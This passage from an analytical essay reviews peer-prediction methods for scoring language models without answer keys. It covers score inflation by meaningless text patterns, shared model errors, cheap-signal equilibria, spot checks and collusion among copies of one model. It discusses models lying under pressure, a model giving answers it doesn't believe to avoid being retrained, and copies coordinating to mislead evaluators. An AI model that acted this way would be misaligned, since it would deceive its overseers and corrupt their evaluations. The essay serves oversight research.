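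Robertson and Koyejo tested four surface changes on summaries of Reddit posts, including flipping the case of every fifth character and inserting fixed markers. All four raised the average same-source score, by between 0.03 and 0.11. The method could still distinguish faithful agents from problematic ones, but agents rewarded by this score could have done better by adopting a common, meaningless pattern. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't test agents that actively seek to maximise their overlap with others.

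In *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison on seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They altered each response and scored both versions against the same unaltered reference. This resembles the counterfactual comparison, with the reference serving as an honest peer. Six of the alterations remove information, for example by deleting every other sentence, and should lower the score. Six others are meant to inflate the score without adding information, for example with empty filler or exaggerated claims, and should not raise it.

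LLM-as-a-judge agreed best with human ratings, where these were available, but was susceptible to the score-inflating alterations. Scores based on mutual information resisted them much better. One of the scores tested uses the same formula as Qiu and colleagues, with the reference as the target. The most robust was a new score that splits the reference into separate statements, uses a language model to check whether the response supports each one, and subtracts the support the response gives to statements from an unrelated task, so generic remarks add little to the score.

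Xu and colleagues also prove that if a score misestimates the true mutual information by at most ε for every manipulation in some class, none of those manipulations can raise the expected score by more than 2ε. But ε may be large for strange text that the scoring model handles badly, so an experiment is needed to find out how large. Their experiment is a good start, though a score passes whenever they find no statistically significant increase. It also tests only twelve fixed alterations, and a model trained against the score might find another that raises it.

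### Peer prediction as a training signal without payment

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, by Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), trains three small models together, each with 1 to 2 billion parameters. The models answer a mathematics question in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer serves as the group's conclusion. Each of the other two models then computes how much its own answer raises the probability it assigns to this conclusion. The models swap positions between rounds of training. Training used no answer key, and average accuracy rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points on three sets of problems. The models were tested on the same questions they trained on, so it isn't clear how far the gains extend to new ones.

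The score resembles Qiu and colleagues' formula, but the method uses it in nearly the opposite way. Each model trains on its own answer, and a higher score makes the update smaller. This is meant to make a model change less if it already agrees with the group. As the algorithm is written, however, training makes a model's own answer more likely, and the effect is strongest when that answer helped least to predict the conclusion. The gains therefore did not come from rewarding informative answers. The models also see one another's work and have no incentive to deceive.

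Internal Coherence Maximization, a method described by Anthropic, is even less like a payment scheme. It searches for labels that are logically consistent and help predict one another, then fine-tunes a model on them. The labels come from the model itself, so there are no separate participants whose honesty the scores could reward. Qiu and colleagues list the method's connection to peer prediction as a question for future work in their slides.

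### Parts of the equilibrium claim without a test

None of these experiments involved paying an expert or instructing one to mislead, so the claim that an incentive can replace trust in the expert has a proof but no experimental support. In a fairly simple test, researchers could tell an expert to favour one participant, measure how much this damages the rankings, and then train the expert with its payment as the reward to see whether its forecasts become honest. The expert should be a large model capable of strategic deception.

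No experiment trained sources, targets and experts together on their peer-prediction scores either. Peer Elicitation Games let several discriminators learn from one another's reports simultaneously, but it has no expert, and its discriminators started as ordinary, non-deceptive models. The theory gives most cause for concern about joint training, because an expert scores highest when the participants become perfectly predictable. A useful experiment would start with mostly deceptive participants, recompute the scores after every update, and check the results against questions with known answers. The participants could become honest, converge on a shared falsehood, or give identical answers to everything, and existing results give little basis for predicting which.

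The slides also propose adding human participants to represent human preferences and make collusion harder, but the experiments used only language models. Those models are now old. The largest model that Qiu and colleagues tested as a deceiver was Gemma2-27B, released in 2024. It produced falsehoods in response to a prompt that did not mention the score.

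## What honest equilibrium reports do not guarantee

Even if the experiments that nobody has run yet all turned out well, and every model in a group reported its own signal honestly, the evaluator would learn only what the models believe. Those beliefs could be false, or concern something other than what the evaluator wanted to know. The honesty would also last only while the models optimized nothing except their scores and never deviated together.

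### Honest reports of a shared mistake

A peer-prediction score depends only on the reports and the forecasts, so the same reports earn the same scores whichever answer is right. A model that shares its peers' mistakes can therefore outscore one that makes fewer mistakes.

For example, three models answer many yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer is yes for half of them. Models A and B learned from the same text, always agree, and are right 70% of the time. Model C is right 80% of the time, and its errors are independent of theirs. All three are honest, and the expert knows how their answers are related.

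| Model | Accuracy | Average score under Qiu and colleagues' formula |
|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 0.36 |
| B | 70% | 0.36 |
| C | 80% | 0.03 |

A and B predict each other perfectly, which is worth ln 2 ≈ 0.69 to each. C agrees with them only 62% of the time, which is worth 0.03. C can't do better by lying, because garbling its answers would only make them less informative about A's and B's. So honesty is an equilibrium, but ranking the models by score puts C last even though it is the most accurate.

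Training on these scores could spread the mistake. Whenever C disagrees with A and B, C's answer scores lowest, even though A and B are wrong in 63% of these cases. A developer who trains on the best and worst answers therefore teaches the model to prefer the answer A and B gave.

Collecting beliefs and judging them are separate jobs, and an evaluator is better off with honest mistakes than with lies. This supports using peer prediction to collect answers, but someone who uses the score to rank or train models is also using it to judge them.

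### What the better informed can predict

Qiu and colleagues have a more ambitious reply, which their puzzle about the rolling circles illustrates. Someone who knows that the answer is 4 can guess that others will say 3, but someone who thinks it is 3 cannot guess that others will say 4. If the better informed can generally predict the less informed in this way, an evaluator could identify the experts without knowing the answer. According to the slides, one can prove this only under "some rather strong assumptions".

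Kong, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Eliciting Thinking Hierarchy without a Prior*, tested the idea on people with the same puzzle and others. Each respondent gave an answer and guessed what other people would answer. If 3 and 4 were the only answers, the method would rank 4 above 3 when more people answered 4 and predicted 3 than answered 3 and predicted 4. With more answers, it looks for the ranking that best fits this pattern overall. In the experiment, 134 people answered 3 and 16 answered 4, yet the method ranked 4 first.

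| Type of question | Questions | Most popular answer correct | Top-ranked answer correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 35 | 24 | 29 |
| The board game Go | 30 | 23 | 28 |
| General knowledge | 44 | 35 | 41 |
| Pronunciation of Chinese characters | 43 | 34 | 36 |

Across all 152 questions, the method cut wrong answers from 36 to 18. This is good evidence that the asymmetry exists and that an evaluator can use it.

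The method can't find a correct answer that nobody gives, so it doesn't help with a misconception that the whole group shares. It also requires the people who know the right answer to know the tempting wrong one, and sometimes they don't. In one question, 85% of a city's taxis are green and the rest are blue, and a witness who is right 80% of the time says that a taxi was blue. The chance that it was blue is 41%. Respondents who got this right predicted the common mistake, 80%, but they didn't predict the answers 12% and 20%. Respondents who had answered 80% did predict those two answers.

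The asymmetry can even favour the person who is wrong. A method that rewards the better predictor would favour someone who believes a conspiracy theory over a historian who has never come across it, because the believer can usually say what the official account is, while the historian can't describe the theory.

Kong and colleagues also didn't need to address strategic answers, since they paid most respondents a flat fee, and they leave incentives for future work. The scoring formula for language models provides an incentive, but participants don't report predictions. As shown earlier, the formula gives two participants identical scores if the expert's forecasts are consistent. With more participants, knowing the right answer helps a participant only if the expert can use that answer to predict what the others will say. The expert has to know quite a lot about the puzzle to infer from "4"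 that the target will say 3.

### How often language models share mistakes

The example with models A and B matters in practice because language models make related mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often two models choose the same wrong option when both answer a multiple-choice question incorrectly.

| | HuggingFace leaderboard | Helm leaderboard |
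|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Expected agreement if models picked wrong options at random | 13% | 33% |
| Observed agreement | 42% | 60% |

Comparing the models' agreement on wrong answers with random picking overstates how similar the models are, because some wrong options are more plausible than others and would attract even models with nothing in common. But a peer-prediction score rewards a predictable mistake whatever causes the agreement.

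Models agreed more often when they came from the same company. More accurate models also agreed more often with each other, even when they came from different companies. Errors in the answer key could explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement, since accurate models would agree on correct answers that the key marks as wrong.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a different measure and also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable. Two unrelated models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions, so raw agreement makes good models look alike. Their measure therefore subtracts the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. It also accounts for how much probability each model gives to every option.

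Shared mistakes also mean that a large group contains less evidence than its size suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten language models acting as judges and found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of any two. They estimate that the ten carry about as much information as 3.5 independent judges. A standard formula gives almost the same figure. If n judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth

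n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones, which is 10 / 2.89 ≈ 3.5 here. As n grows, the result approaches 1/ρ, or about 4.8, so a thousand such judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. The dependence was stronger among the most accurate judges, including those from different companies.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a legal benchmark, shows how shared errors can weaken voting. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model had the correct answer on 98.4% of questions, so the vote often missed a correct answer that some model had given, though some of those answers may have been lucky guesses.

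Shared mistakes also affect LLM-as-a-judge. Kim and colleagues show that a judge overstates the accuracy of models weaker than itself because it accepts wrong answers that it would have given too. Goel and colleagues report that a 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers and 67% of a larger Llama model's, even though the Llama model was ten percentage points more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions. Shared mistakes therefore don't favor a judge over peer prediction, but they are a reason to test either method on questions with known answers, separately for each subject.

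### Agreement on the wrong signal

An honest report may not tell the evaluator what they wanted to know, because an agent can observe more than one thing about a question. A student grading a classmate's essay can read it closely or glance at its length and spelling. If all the graders glance, they may agree with each other more than if they had all read the essay, and each would still be reporting something they really observed. Similarly, a language model judging a research proposal can follow its argument or react to its style or the author's name.

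Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, modeled this problem. Each agent can get a high-quality signal about an object with effort, or a low-quality signal without it. In the simplest case, the low-quality signal is unrelated to the object's quality, but every agent sees the same one. They consider *universal* schemes, which work for any group of three or more agents and don't require the operator to know how the high-quality signals are distributed.

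A proof shows that no universal scheme can guarantee that honest reporting of the high-quality signal is the highest-reward equilibrium. The operator sees only the reports. If a scheme rewards one pattern of reports more than another, there is a possible situation in which the low-effort signal produces the better-rewarded pattern and the high-quality signal produces the other. If the scheme rewards every pattern equally, the high-quality signal has no advantage. Since the high-quality signal takes more effort, there is always some situation in which every agent is better off reporting the low-effort one.

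The theorem proves that such situations exist, not that they are common. But an evaluator who doesn't know how the signals are distributed can't tell from the reports whether she is in one. The product raters who coordinated on serial numbers were an example.

### Paying for what the cheap signal leaves out

Kong and Schoenebeck (2018), in *Eliciting Expertise without Verification*, respond by paying separately for each layer of information. In their example, graders can observe an essay's length, writing quality and content quality. Content quality is the hardest to judge and the one graders agree on least. The table shows how much information a grader shares with a peer who has observed all three.

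| What the grader observes | Effort for a quick grader | Information shared with the peer |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 1 | 0.6931 |
| Length and writing | 2 | 0.9190 |
| Length, writing and quality | 5 | 0.9305 |

Judging quality takes three more units of effort but adds only 0.0115. If the operator simply paid for shared information, she would have to multiply the payments by about 260 to make that effort worthwhile. Each grader who judged quality would then receive about 243 units for five units of effort.

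Under the layered scheme, graders report all three observations. The operator pays for the information a grader's report adds about the peer's quality signal, beyond what the peer's reports on length and writing provide. On this layer, a grader who has judged quality earns almost three times as much as one who hasn't (0.0115 against 0.0041, before scaling). By putting nearly all the money on this layer, the operator can get the same work from a quick grader for about 5 units.

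The scheme relies on the same asymmetry as the circle puzzle. Kong and Schoenebeck assume that agents with more expertise also know what agents with less would say. For example, most people say Florida when asked which US state is closest to Africa. Someone who knows that the answer is Maine can probably guess this, so she can report Maine as her answer and Florida as the superficial one. The operator must either know which signals are superficial or have enough tasks to learn this from the reports. At least two agents must also find the hardest layer worth the effort, because otherwise a careful agent has no other careful agent's report to match.

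When the superficial information is already available as text, the operator doesn't need to ask for it. In a second version of their scheme for reviews, Lu and colleagues show the language model the abstract of the paper under review before it forecasts the peer's review. A reviewer who only restates the abstract then adds nothing to the forecast. On reviews from a machine-learning conference, both versions gave human reviews the highest average scores, followed by GPT-4 reviews and then GPT-3.5 reviews. The version with the abstract penalised the machine-written reviews more. Showing the model the abstract can't remove the effect of superficial signals that the abstract doesn't contain, such as the author's fame.

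Another option is to correct the reports afterwards and leave the payments unchanged. *Calibrating “Cheap Signals” in Peer Review without a Prior* (Lu and Kong, 2023) gives an example in which 80% of careful reviewers would accept one paper and 20% would accept another. Suppose half the reviewers of the first paper reject it without reading it properly, perhaps because its proof is short, and half the reviewers of the second accept it because its proof is long. Then 40% of reviewers accept the good paper and 60% accept the bad one.

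The correction compares each result with what reviewers expected. If careful reviewers accept half of all papers, a reviewer who understands the bias expects 25% acceptance for a paper with a short proof and 75% for one with a long proof. The good paper did 15 points better than expected and the bad one 15 points worse, so the corrected scores rank the good paper higher. The full formula also divides by a measure of how closely reviewers' ratings are related, in case one paper's reviewers are more careless than the other's. Lu and Kong assume that reviewers are honest, reason perfectly about probabilities and allow for the bias when they predict one another's ratings. A language model that doesn't know it favours long proofs wouldn't meet the last condition.

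### When a few checks do better

In practice, an evaluator can nearly always check some answers, as a teacher can grade some essays herself. The evaluator could add these checks to a peer-prediction scheme, or she could drop peer prediction. She would then pay for agreement with the trusted grade on checked answers and pay a fixed amount for the rest. Gao and colleagues compare the two methods and conclude that the simpler one, without peer prediction, needs fewer checks.

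A small example shows why. Half of the essays are good, a careful grader judges 75% of them correctly, and the trusted grader is always right. A superficial feature, such as a long title, appears in half of the essays and is unrelated to quality. Both the checks and the peer payments follow Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule, which rewards agreement on the same essay and subtracts agreement on unrelated ones. Careful reading takes effort equivalent to 0.025 units of payment.

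| The grader reports | Checked against the trusted grade | Compared with a careful peer | Compared with a superficial peer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| The superficial feature | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

With checks and fixed payments, careful grading is worth the effort if the chance of a check, multiplied by 0.25, exceeds 0.025, which means the chance must be above 10%. Careful grading is then the best strategy whatever the other graders do.

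In the combined scheme, the graders can still earn 0.5 on every unchecked essay by all reporting the superficial feature. Careful grading earns them more than this only if the teacher checks over 64% of the essays, and the superficial reports stop being an equilibrium only if she checks over 70%. Gao and colleagues prove, under fairly mild conditions, that none of the universal schemes they knew of needs fewer checks than the simple method.

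The comparison asks a lot of peer prediction, though, because it requires the careful equilibrium to be the most rewarding one. In the example, careful grading is an equilibrium of the peer payments even without any checks, since a grader with careful peers earns 0.10 after subtracting the effort of reading and nothing by reporting the superficial feature. The extra checks only make the careful equilibrium the most rewarding, so an evaluator who has other grounds for expecting careful peers doesn't need them. The result also counts only checks and treats the payments as free, which is reasonable for grades or training rewards but not for money.

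Spot checks also depend on the agents not knowing which answers the evaluator can check. A student can't tell which essays the teacher will grade, but a language model may well recognise that its evaluator can verify arithmetic but not a research plan. It could then take care only with the arithmetic. Peer prediction is most useful for questions that nobody can check, and spot checks alone give an agent no incentive to take care with those questions once it can identify them.

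Gao and colleagues also describe a compromise by de Alfaro and others, which arranges graders in layers. The teacher checks the top layer, and graders in each lower layer are paid for agreeing with graders in the layer above. If the incentives at the top are strong enough, honesty is the only equilibrium, because every grader can work out from the top down what the layer above will do. This requires each grader to know which layer it is in.

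### Reasons to lie that lie outside the score

Every guarantee so far assumes an agent that wants the highest score. But a model may have been trained to please its user or instructed to protect a company's reputation. It will then lie if it values what the lie would achieve more than the score it expects to lose.

Miller and colleagues' solution for human raters was to multiply the payments, which doesn't carry over easily to language models. A frozen model receives no payment. If a developer trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each question, multiplying all the scores has no effect because their order stays the same.

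Some evidence, such as the softened verdicts that Gupta and colleagues found, suggests that considerations of this kind affect what models say. *MASK*, a benchmark that Scale Labs developed with the Center for AI Safety, tests this more directly and separates lying from being wrong. The tester asks the model a neutral question three times, then asks two related questions, and credits the model with a belief only if all the answers are consistent. The tester then gives the model a reason to say something else and checks whether it contradicts that belief. In 27% of the 500 private test cases, for example, the model's instructions contain certain facts and encourage it to tell the user something that conflicts with them.

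The benchmark's method offers a practical check on the assumption that the score is a model's only incentive. An evaluator could run the same peer-prediction questions with and without pressure to lie and see whether the answers change. If they do, the score's incentive was too weak to prevent the change. Such tests don't show that models have lasting aims of their own, because the benchmark's pressure comes from prompts designed to make seven particular models lie.

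A harder case would be a model that cared about the effects of its training. To avoid being changed, it might give a high-scoring answer that it doesn't believe, or it might accept a low score to bring about some later result. The equilibrium theorem doesn't cover either choice, because it assumes that only the expected score matters to the model.

### Copies that deviate together

In an honest equilibrium, no rater can gain by deviating alone. That is a natural standard for human raters who don't know one another, but copies of one model rarely deviate alone. They have the same weights, so the same prompt gives them the same probabilities for every answer. If a phrase in the question leads one copy to mislead the evaluator, it will probably lead the others to do the same, even if they don't communicate.

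A copy that reasons about its score might also conclude, correctly, that the other copies are reasoning in the same way. It would then compare its score if all of them are honest with its score if all of them lie. Its score can be higher if they all lie, even when lying alone wouldn't raise it, as is the case under Miller and colleagues' original payments.

Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems cover only participants who deceive alone, and that collusion needs further research. As with uninformative equilibria, their formula protects against joint lies only if the expert recognises them. Even then, it doesn't stop copies of a model from coordinating on a signal that takes little effort to produce. The risk is practical, since deceptive majorities sometimes outscored honest participants in their experiments.

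When one set of weights produces every participant's answers, each training update changes all the participants at once. The equilibrium theorem is still relevant if the developer rewards each answer with its own score, because the update then follows the incentive of a single participant whose peers don't change. It is not relevant if she rewards every answer with the group's total score, because the update then also favours answers that raise the other copies' scores, such as answers that are easy to predict.

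Even if all copies of a model are honest, their agreement is evidence about the model more than about the world. Their answers to a question differ only because the software picks words at random according to the model's probabilities, so the expert learns from one copy's answer what the model tends to say. If the model has learned a myth as fact, four honest copies will agree that it is true.

The usual remedy is to use different models, which helps. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of the HuggingFace leaderboard, two models of average accuracy with different companies and architectures chose the same wrong option about 40% of the time, compared with about 54% for models that shared both. A phrase that triggers deception in one model is also less likely to trigger it in a model trained by another company. But 40% is still three times the rate expected from random picking, so using different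 models removes only a minor part of the overlap.

In their slides, Qiu and colleagues compare a large and diverse group to a blockchain, which keeps working even if some of its computers are faulty or malicious. Such systems typically require that more than two thirds of their computers work properly, which is safe to assume only if the computers don't all fail for the same reason. A hundred copies of one model would amount to a single computer. The evaluator would have to count independent sources of failure, which is difficult when companies train their models on much of the same text and sometimes on each other's output.

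Models with different training are less likely to coordinate, but they are also less likely to share a common prior, which the theory assumes. The theorem meant to replace that assumption fails for a model with an unusual prior. Copies of one model come closest to sharing a prior but are the most likely to deviate together.
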